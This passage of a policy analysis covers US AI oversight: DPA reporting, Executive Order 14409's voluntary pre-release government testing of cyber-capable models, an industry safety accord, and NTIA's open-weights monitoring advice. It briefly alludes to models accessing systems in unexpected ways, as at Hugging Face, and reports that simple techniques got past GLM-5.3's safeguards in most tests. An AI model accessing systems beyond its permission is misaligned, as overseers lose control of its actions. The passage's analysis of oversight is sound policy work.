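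While section 705 remains in force, the President could survey AI companies again without a new statute. A one-off survey would not need a new regulation either, because existing rules already oblige companies to answer. In 2024, BIS issued a mandatory survey 88 days after the order was signed. A standing duty to report every quarter would take longer, because BIS would have to propose a rule and take comments again. BIS could perhaps get a similar result by sending a new survey every few months, though it would have to avoid asking for information it already had.

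The present administration does not object in general to using the DPA. In October 2026 it announced plans to use the Act to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). BIS is also still surveying industry. In November the government announced that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defence, which Newsroom America files under the DPA. The obstacle to a new AI survey is therefore the administration's choice of voluntary cooperation, as shown in Executive Order 14409. It could reverse that choice fairly quickly.

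### An order compared with a statute

The main advantage of an executive order is speed. American companies received a compulsory survey in January 2024, about eighteen months before the AI Act's duty to notify took effect. The order also let the Commerce Department adjust the thresholds without going through Congress, and within a year BIS had proposed new ones for computing clusters.

The disadvantage of an executive order is that the next president can revoke it without a vote in Congress, as happened to Executive Order 14110 after 448 days. Repealing Article 52 of the AI Act would require a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The July 2026 amendments did not change Article 52.

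A final BIS rule would have been somewhat harder to remove than the order. The new administration would probably have had to propose a repeal and collect comments, which could have taken months. But under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can overturn a recent regulation by a simple majority, and it could have done this to a rule that BIS finished in the last weeks of the Biden administration. To be reasonably safe, BIS would have had to start much earlier than September 2024.

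A reporting duty based on legislation isn't always durable either. The DPA, a statute, lapsed for weeks in 2025. During that time, a quarterly reporting rule based on section 705 would presumably have had no legal basis, even under a president who supported it. Such a duty can fail because the president withdraws the order or because Congress misses a deadline on a bill unrelated to AI.

Durability matters more for reporting than for some other kinds of regulation. Much of Bullock's case for the rule was that BIS would learn over several years which questions to ask and how to interpret the answers, but one survey doesn't teach an agency very much. Companies also have less reason to build good reporting systems if they expect the duty to disappear after the next election.

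An act of Congress that expressly required AI developers to report would settle the argument about section 705, and no president could revoke it alone. It could leave the thresholds to an agency, as both the order and the AI Act do, to keep them current. A president who disliked the law could still decline to enforce it, but companies that stopped reporting would be taking a risk, because the duty would still apply under the next president.

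## Voluntary pre-release access under Executive Order 14409

Biden's order required companies to describe their models to the government. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead lets a company choose whether to give officials up to 30 days to test the model itself before its first outside users get access.

### How section 3 works

The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the scheme. The Pentagon acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Under the White House text, a developer that takes part goes through roughly these steps:

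1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold.
2. Officials assess the model with classified benchmarks.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.
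5. The developer releases the model to those partners.

A developer can drop out at any point. Section 3 contains no rules about when or how the general public gets the model.

The Director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting other officials, and the public can't see the threshold or the tests behind it. A developer can work out from its own records whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP, but it can't check a model against a secret threshold, so it has to start by asking the government whether the model meets it. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so a developer might learn whether its model meets the threshold but not how close it came.

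Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities worry American officials most. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The federation wants research centres that already work for the Pentagon, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments, while federal agencies keep the final decision. It concedes that this would take extra time, which could be a problem when the whole window is 30 days.

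The threshold is also based only on cyber capabilities. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but was poor at hacking, would fall outside the order. It could have counted as a dual-use foundation model under Biden's order.

### When the 30 days run

Under section 3(b), developers provide access for a limited period "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many reports, including Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, instead describe the window as 30 days before public release. Just Security's legal commentary *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that press accounts of a review before public release are therefore mistaken, unless they use "public" in an unusual sense.

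Suppose Saltmarsh finishes a model called Avocet, which is very good at finding flaws in software, and sells access to it without publishing the weights. Saltmarsh uses the full 30 days and then gives its partners six weeks.

| Date | What happens | Who can use Avocet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Government access begins | Saltmarsh and government testers |
| 1 May | Saltmarsh releases Avocet to trusted partners | The same, plus some banks and a maker of hospital software |
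| 12 June | Saltmarsh releases Avocet to the public | Anyone |

Under the order's actual text, the public gets Avocet on 12 June in this example, 72 days after the government, though Saltmarsh could have chosen a different date. Under the common misreading, public release would have been on 1 May.

The partner stage matters because flaws still have to be fixed after testers find them. If government testers discover in April that Avocet can break into a hospital program, the program's maker still has to write a patch and get hospitals to install it. Section 2 of the order supports this stage by telling agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

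If Saltmarsh skipped the partner stage and released Avocet to everyone on 1 May, the common description would be right in practice. The order doesn't require a gap between partner and public release, and "up to 30 days" means Saltmarsh could offer the government three days.

The partner stage has no time limit either. Just Security warns that a developer and the government might agree never to release a model broadly and to keep it for themselves and a few favoured companies. The text allows this, but a developer that has spent heavily on training would usually want more customers than a few banks, so it would need a strong reason to agree.

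The order also does not explain what happens if the testers are still working on day 30, or still disagree with the developer about a repair. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that the developer could apparently go ahead with the release, knowing that it risked legal and financial retaliation.

### What stands behind a voluntary scheme

Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on developing, publishing or distributing new AI models.

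The President gave up very little in this clause, because he had no power to impose a compulsory permit system on his own. According to Just Security, such a system would have needed an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and without one the courts would have blocked it quickly. Biden's order rested on the Defense Production Act, but Trump's names no particular statute.

The clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", so the Commerce Department kept its power over exports, and it used that power against Anthropic ten days later.

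Section 5 also denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court. If the NSA wrongly decided that Avocet was a covered model, Saltmarsh could not sue under the order, and neither could a bank that officials left off the list of partners. By contrast, a provider under the AI Act can ask for reassessment of a designation or challenge it in the EU courts. Saltmarsh can decline to take part if it does not fear the consequences, but that option does not help the bank.

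### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software. The Brennan Center warned that attackers could use that ability to freeze payment networks or shut down hospitals.

The government could already see new models through agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2024. These agreements did not cover all the leading laboratories, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and did not require anyone to publish the test results. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, many other leading laboratories later opened their models to the same Commerce Department testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

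The institute thought it was enough for developers to share any model with substantially new abilities a few weeks before release, and for officials to warn the right people through existing channels, with no new legal authority. The order set up something close to this, after a more ambitious plan and a failed draft. The main change is in who runs the process, with the NSA setting the standard and NIST having only a consultative role under section 3.

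In early May, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models, according to New York Times reporting cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials preferred a weaker system that would let the government see models first but not block them. The final order follows this weaker approach, but only for cyber-capable models.

Trump had earlier refused to sign a draft with a 90-day review period because he was concerned it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March, was instrumental in the delay and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the shorter period was the only major difference between the signed order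 and the leaked draft.

The cut mattered more to testers than to the companies that had to repair their software. It shortened the government's access to the model by 60 days, but developers can still give their partners three months.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration had still not published it by mid-October, Conner noted, and does not appear to have done so since.

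According to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the attendees agreed to the arrangement. But one of her sources said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials went through the framework, so some may have agreed to it without knowing much about it. The administration does not appear to have published a list of participants or of models that have been through the process.

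Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. According to Axios, it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This appears to differ from the order's test, which mentions only cyber capabilities. The classified threshold may clarify which models are covered for officials with access to it.

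Nolan adds that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible and didn't want early checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Later training can change what a model can do, so testing a late version lets officials examine nearly the same model that customers will get. But a developer with a launch date a month away has less time to fix any problems officials find, and more reason to dispute them.

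Another leaked detail is that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework goes further than any notification duty, because it would restrict how a company uses an unreleased model internally. The AI Act is unclear on such use. But "employees" could also mean government employees, which seems at least as likely because the sentence appeared next to a description of secure storage and access logs.

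#### Open-source developers and the case for publication

The order covers "AI models" without distinguishing between open and closed ones. The framework introduced the exclusion of open models, and reportedly also states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

Some of the people Nolan spoke to thought being left out of the government review could help open-source companies catch up, while others feared it would set them back. A hospital choosing between a closed model that the NSA has examined and an open model that the agency hasn't may treat the review as a seal of approval. Companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they were allowed to submit a model. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so those developers had little chance to raise this question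 beforehand.

The exclusion of open models may not last. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to them, but no extension appears to have followed by early December.

The Daily Signal's sources defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, replied that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. His distinction is persuasive because the government seems to have drawn it too. Constantin reports that it classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework. Agencies can also publish a document before it is final, as BIS did with its draft reporting rule. By September, a coalition of groups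 from the left and the right was asking for publication.

The secrecy also prevents small companies from preparing for the process, and software makers that want to be trusted partners don't know how to qualify. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST publish criteria for partners, which would reveal nothing about the NSA's tests.

### What the government gains and loses

Officials learn much more from access to a model than from a report. Under the BIS draft rule, they would have read Saltmarsh's own account of its red-teaming, possibly after Avocet was released. With access, they can repeat Saltmarsh's tests, try attacks its engineers never thought of, and use classified knowledge that Saltmarsh isn't allowed to have. They can also find out whether the company's account is too optimistic.

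Companies may also be more willing to hand over a model if they can set conditions. Section 3 provides for the protection of confidentiality and intellectual property, and a developer that regrets taking part can decline next time. It isn't clear that Congress would have passed a law compelling every laboratory to give the NSA its best unreleased model, so voluntary access may have been the only kind available in June 2026.

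By making access voluntary, the government gives up any assurance that it will hear about every important model. Under a reporting duty, a company that reports nothing either has nothing to report or is breaking the law. Under a voluntary scheme, it may also have chosen not to share what it has, so officials can't use the submissions they receive to work out what they are missing.

Agencies also learn about models later under the new framework, which provides for voluntary access to a model that is almost ready to launch. A reporting duty can cover planned training runs, as Biden's order did. An agency that wants to hire testers or build a suitable test network would need more warning. The timing matters because some of the agencies involved are understaffed. The Brennan Center notes that CISA, the Homeland Security agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, has lost a third of its staff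 and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump.

So far, the largest American developers have mostly cooperated. Forlini reports that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, and that officials worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6. According to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), participants want to be in the government's "good graces". That incentive is strong for companies that have federal contracts or are wary of export controls like those on Anthropic, but weak for start-ups that are unknown in Washington.

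The voluntary framework doesn't work at all on foreign laboratories. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. This gap is a poor argument for a compulsory scheme, at least one like the BIS draft, which would also have missed a Chinese company training in China. A duty would mainly add coverage of American companies that are new, small or on bad terms with the administration.

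Anthropic shows why the last group matters. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. A company in that position has reason to distrust the officials who would test its models. A legal duty would at least give it the same obligations as its competitors.

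Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring a short notice of every large training run and leaving access voluntary, so that officials would know which models to ask for. Nolan mentions one bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would give a civilian agency oversight of the most capable models.

Critics argue that the scheme already works as a licence. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", but the company complied. It opened the model to the public on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given it the "green light". The administration's answer is section 3(c), along with its stated preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, which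 the vice president repeated in September, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). This is a good answer to the legal objection, since OpenAI could have launched on 26 June without breaking any rule in the order, but it does little to answer the practical objection, because OpenAI waited anyway. However, the delay lasted only 13 days and happened before the framework existed, so it is weak evidence of how the finished scheme works.

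### The accord and its December deadlines

On 29 September, the administration announced a second voluntary arrangement, an accord with leading AI companies titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its four points focus on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, though Duball lists Elon Musk's AI company xAI in place of SpaceX. Microsoft, which attended the August meeting on the framework, did not sign.

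The accord had no deadlines at first. The six companies agreed to some on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which officials call the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates from the White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
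| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent board committee that will check compliance |

The controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Access of this kind fairly describes what went wrong at Hugging Face. Such behaviour can occur during a company's own tests, months before a 30-day review of a nearly finished model, so the review might not catch it. An internal team that watches models throughout development has a better chance of catching it.

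None of the five dated commitments involves telling the government about a model before release, so the accord does not fill the gaps in the framework's coverage. The commitments are also fairly easy to keep, because the board committee is only an aim and, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the first audit a year later, and still meet its deadline.

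## The NTIA's recommendation to monitor open weights

A government that learns of an open-weight model before its release still has to decide whether to let the developer publish it. In Section 4.6 of his executive order, Biden asked for advice on that question from the NTIA, which advises the President on telecommunications and internet policy. After a required public consultation, the agency recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor the weights but not restrict them.

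### The consultation

The NTIA opened its consultation on 21 February 2024 and gave people five weeks to reply. Its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), contains about 40 questions. Some concern definitions, such as whether weights are "widely available" once 10,000 organisations have them, or a million. Others bear directly on advance notice, such as how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one and whether anyone can regain control of weights after publication.

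The agency received 332 written comments (NTIA, 2024). They came from AI developers such as Google and OpenAI, from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, and from trade associations, think tanks and campaign groups, including the Future of Life Institute. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the think tank CNAS, Withers (2024) argued that rising costs and growing secrecy might increase the lag between closed models and comparable open ones.

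### Three options

The report that followed, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), compared three policies: restrict the weights, monitor the models while keeping the capacity to act, or accept and perhaps promote openness.

Restriction could mean a ban on publishing certain weights, export controls, licences for firms that receive the weights, staged release to progressively larger groups, or official approval before publication. Supporters hoped to keep models trained on biological data away from people who want to make weapons, and to stop rival states from building on American research.

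The NTIA saw serious drawbacks to restricting open weights. Independent researchers would lose a way to study how models work and fail, and investment and talent could move to countries with looser rules. Restrictions might also miss the open image models that people were already using to make child sexual abuse material, because those models had far fewer than ten billion parameters, the NTIA's minimum for a dual-use foundation model. If other countries let their developers publish weights, the risk would remain whatever the United States did. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech, as some courts have held for open-source software.

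The government could instead leave open models alone, or promote them through subsidies and its own purchasing. This would put the least regulatory burden on developers and help small businesses and academics who can't afford to train a large model. But officials would learn less about emerging risks, and a model that helped people create new biological or cyber threats could reach anyone, from a foreign army to an amateur.

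Monitoring was the middle option. It would give the government time to hire experts and let it aim any later restriction at a specific danger, while the public kept the benefits of open models. The NTIA admitted that monitoring would be expensive, that compulsory disclosures could expose trade secrets, and that a badly run programme could do little to reduce the risk.

The NTIA chose monitoring because it thought the evidence was too limited to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be.

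### The marginal-risk test

The thinness of the evidence depended partly on what the NTIA was looking for. It wanted to know the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the risk they add beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. A risk counted only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones.
- It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller models and other technology, such as search engines.
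- It comes from models whose weights developers have yet to publish, over and above the weights already available.

The last condition matters mainly for restrictions, which come too late for published weights.

Suppose, for example, that Plover, Saltmarsh's hypothetical open-weight model, can find security flaws in hospital software. To measure its marginal risk, officials would have to compare what an attacker could do with Plover to what the same attacker could do with a closed model, ordinary hacking tools, or open weights from an earlier release.

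The NTIA found mixed evidence on whether open models are riskier than closed ones. Anyone can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights with a little further training, which costs far less than building a new model, and the developer can't see it happening. But OpenAI told the agency that it had disrupted groups linked to foreign governments that were using ChatGPT in cyber operations. The NTIA noted that attackers might therefore use closed models even when open ones are available. OpenAI concluded that keeping its model closed had helped it stop these groups, and both interpretations seem fair.

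Open models looked less alarming when compared with other technology, because attackers could already download free tools such as Metasploit, a program for testing and exploiting security flaws. Such tools had been spreading to less skilled attackers for years. The NTIA thought the biggest near-term increase might be in phishing, where a model writes convincing fraudulent messages. Its most concrete example was the fairly modest claim that Meta's open model Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login credentials.

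The NTIA called the marginal cyber risk of open weights unclear. It had almost no evidence about future models, since most research examined models that had already been released. It also lacked a good measure of how much a given model helps attackers of different skill levels with different kinds of attack. Defenders could use the same abilities to find and repair flaws, which made the net effect even harder to estimate.

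The NTIA reached a similar result on biological and chemical weapons, with the firmer finding that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with these tasks than they could get from the internet. A would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so better instructions may not remove the main obstacle. The agency thought future models might change this, especially those with stronger reasoning or confidential training data.

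### The monitoring programme

The NTIA recommended a programme with three steps.

1. **Collect evidence.** The government should do its own research and pay for outside research. It should also encourage developers to submit to audits and disclose information, and compel them "where appropriate and where authority exists". For each risk, officials should keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses.
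2. **Evaluate it.** Officials should compare the indicators with the thresholds, and measure how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. They should not rely on compute or parameter counts alone. Llama 3 8B fell below the order's size limit but beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.
3. **Act if necessary.** When the marginal risks of a class of models substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, the government could restrict access or reduce the risk in some other way.

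The audits in the first step were meant largely for closed models, because the NTIA reasoned that open models would probably match the capabilities of the best current closed models within months or years. It called this gap the "policymaking runway". If a closed model can first write working attack code in January and an open one can do so in September, officials have eight months to prepare.

The NTIA treated restrictions on open weights as close to a last resort that would require "significant evidence of risk". In many cases it expected other measures to work better, such as controls on dangerous materials, better filters for phishing e-mails, or stronger defences for the systems under threat.

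An appendix shows how a decision might work for the risk that models help more people to make a weapon. The two indicators are how much expertise a person needs when using the model and how easily they can buy the materials. The possible responses are to restrict models (both open weights and access to closed models), to restrict materials, and to put security controls on further training of closed models with sensitive data.

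| Where the materials come from | Average person or hobbyist | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or training controls |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Models or materials | Do nothing |
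| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left the actual thresholds to specialists. In the grid, officials would restrict models if amateurs could make the weapon and the materials were already tightly controlled, because there would be little room to tighten those controls further. If only someone with a doctorate could make the weapon, restricting models would not be among the listed responses.

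#### Where the information would come from

The NTIA wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, partly because of staffing and partly because only developers had some of the necessary information.

Officials can download and test a published model without permission, but early warning depends on knowing what closed and unreleased models can do. In July 2024, the obvious source of that information was the reporting duty in the same executive order. Trump revoked the order 174 days after the NTIA published its advice. The agency's plan did not formally depend on the duty, but the agency never identified another law that would compel the audits. From January 2025, officials had to rely on what companies chose to share.

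### Objections and replies

The NTIA itself raised the most serious objection to monitoring open weights. Evidence that would justify restricting them "might arise only after" developers have released models with the dangerous capability. If the government waits for that evidence before acting, the harm could be irreversible.

Officials can act before a dangerous open model appears, because a closed model will usually reach the same capabilities first. This works only if open models stay behind and the government can act before they catch up. The second condition is harder to meet. BIS took more than ten months to get from Biden's order to a draft reporting rule, which was a much simpler measure than a restriction on publishing model weights. If a government expects a lag of six months, it needs to settle its thresholds and legal powers before the closed model arrives. The NTIA recommended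 preparing thresholds and responses in advance, but it left the question of legal authority largely open.

The NTIA also argued that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to decide whether a ban was justified. That is true of a complete ban, but under a staged release, outside researchers could get the weights first and gather much of that evidence before the public release, which nobody can undo. The NTIA listed staged release among the restrictions but did not explain why it would fail.

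Marginal risk is also hard to measure, as the cyber case shows. Because the test requires significant evidence to justify restrictions, a developer can publish a model when nobody knows what it will do. A critic could reasonably want the opposite rule because publication is irreversible. But restrictions also cause harms that are hard to reverse, such as the loss of researchers and users to foreign developers.

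The third condition could also let risk build up gradually. If ten models come out in turn, each slightly better at hacking than the one before, all ten could pass the test because none adds much to the risk from the weights already available. Yet the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first. The NTIA warned that its test did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist, but it gave no rule for stopping such a sequence.

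The best defence of the marginal risk test is that it suits decisions about whether to restrict a particular model. If nine models are already out, restricting the tenth removes only the danger that the tenth adds. But a decision about how much to spend on protecting hospitals should depend on the total danger. CNAS (2026) makes a related argument that Americans should judge the risk of Chinese AI by what the systems can do, and not only by how far behind they are.

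### American policy since 2024

The change of president moved policy towards the NTIA's third option. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open-source and open-weight models and let developers decide whether to publish weights. It also gave the NTIA the new task of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

The administration continued to monitor open-weight models while promoting them. The NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after release. The administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had it continue testing. Much of its published work concerns Chinese open-weight models. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and found it the most capable Chinese model at that time but behind the leading American ones.

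The government does not appear to have published the middle part of the NTIA's plan, the thresholds that connect a test result to a response. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is classified, and the framework under that order excludes open models. If CAISI found that an unreleased American open-weight model was extremely dangerous, outsiders could not predict what officials would do.

Axios reported in August 2026 that the administration had considered an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It had also considered using the Entity List, which cuts listed companies off from American trade unless a licence is granted, and issuing an official advisory against using the models. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks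 of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### How long the runway turned out to be

By 2026 several bodies were measuring what the NTIA had called the policymaking runway. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made similar comparisons of cyber skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, uses an index of cyber benchmarks to assess the next version, GLM-5.3.

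| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber (CAISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index (Barry) | The closed frontier at an earlier date | 6 to 7 months |

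The rows come from different tests, so the differences between them don't mean much. Together they put the lag at the short end of the "months or years" the NTIA expected, with no sign of the long delay Withers thought possible. Four to seven months is enough time to warn software makers, but very little for an agency that has to write a new rule.

Kimi K3, a larger model from Moonshot, shows how quickly monitors can work when they have access. Moonshot released it as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The model broke through a deliberately vulnerable 32-step test network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In a separate test, it wrote no complete exploits, while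 leading American models managed 20 of 41 tasks (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The public had an official assessment about four days before the weights were due, but only because Moonshot had released the online version first. Neither government could have made Moonshot delay the weights if the results had been worse.

#### GLM-5.3 as a test of the advice

GLM-5.3 is a harder case. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because the model could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Vetted security partners tested the model during those two weeks, and Z.ai then published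 the weights under a permissive licence (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 too could build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, so they have an interest in this result.

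Other testers found large gains. The security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, which was the firm's best recorded result for an openly available model but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

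In 2024 the NTIA could not say whether open weights added much to the risk of cyberattacks. There is now decent evidence on all three conditions for GLM-5.3. Attackers can misuse it more easily than the closed models in Anthropic's comparison, it does work that older hacking tools can't do alone, and it is better than earlier open-weight models. The tests measure ability in a laboratory and don't show how many extra attacks will follow.

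American restrictions would not have kept these weights from the public, since a Chinese company published them. This was one of the NTIA's arguments against restriction, and it looks stronger now than in 2024. The delay before attackers had comparable models was also useful. Fasano and colleagues write that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during that time. This is close to the NTIA's alternative to controlling weights, which was to make systems sturdier, although a private company's decision started the work.

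The NTIA's finding that no model offers more help with biological weapons than the internet has held up less well, and is no longer a safe basis for policy. According to UK AISI, frontier models now beat experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. These results don't prove that models help an amateur make a weapon, and they aren't specifically about open models. But if open models catch up within months here too, a threshold agreed in advance would be most valuable for this risk.

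### The House chairmen's report

In 2024, one of the NTIA's main geopolitical worries was that rival states would use American open weights. It observed that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. Since then, Chinese open-weight language models seem to have caught up with or pulled ahead of those from other countries, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. The worry in Washington is now largely the reverse, that American companies depend on Chinese weights.

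Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation into US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models in April 2026. The House Select Committee on China announced the results on 20 November in its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies used Chinese models for customer service, programming and inventory tracking (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

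The chairmen found that such models were already in wide use across the economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Much of that use is hard to trace, since a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The chairmen compared this with equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei, which small American phone companies kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later paid for a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is limited because a company can run downloaded weights on its own computers without a connection to China. The chairmen were partly concerned that a model's training could affect its behaviour in ways that ordinary tests miss.

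In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also disputes that the lag is reassuring. It argues that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. It cites GLM-5.3's similarity to Mythos Preview five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, which suggests that the lag hasn't vanished. The two claims are closer than they seem, because a six-month lag offers little safety if the model from six months ago was already dangerous.

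The chairmen cite one case of harm outside a laboratory. Over several days in September and October, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. Under the NTIA's test, this shows that attackers use open weights, but not whether the attack would have failed without them.

Their twelve recommendations, as Smalley summarises them, include:

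- an American initiative to build competitive open-weight models
- a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models

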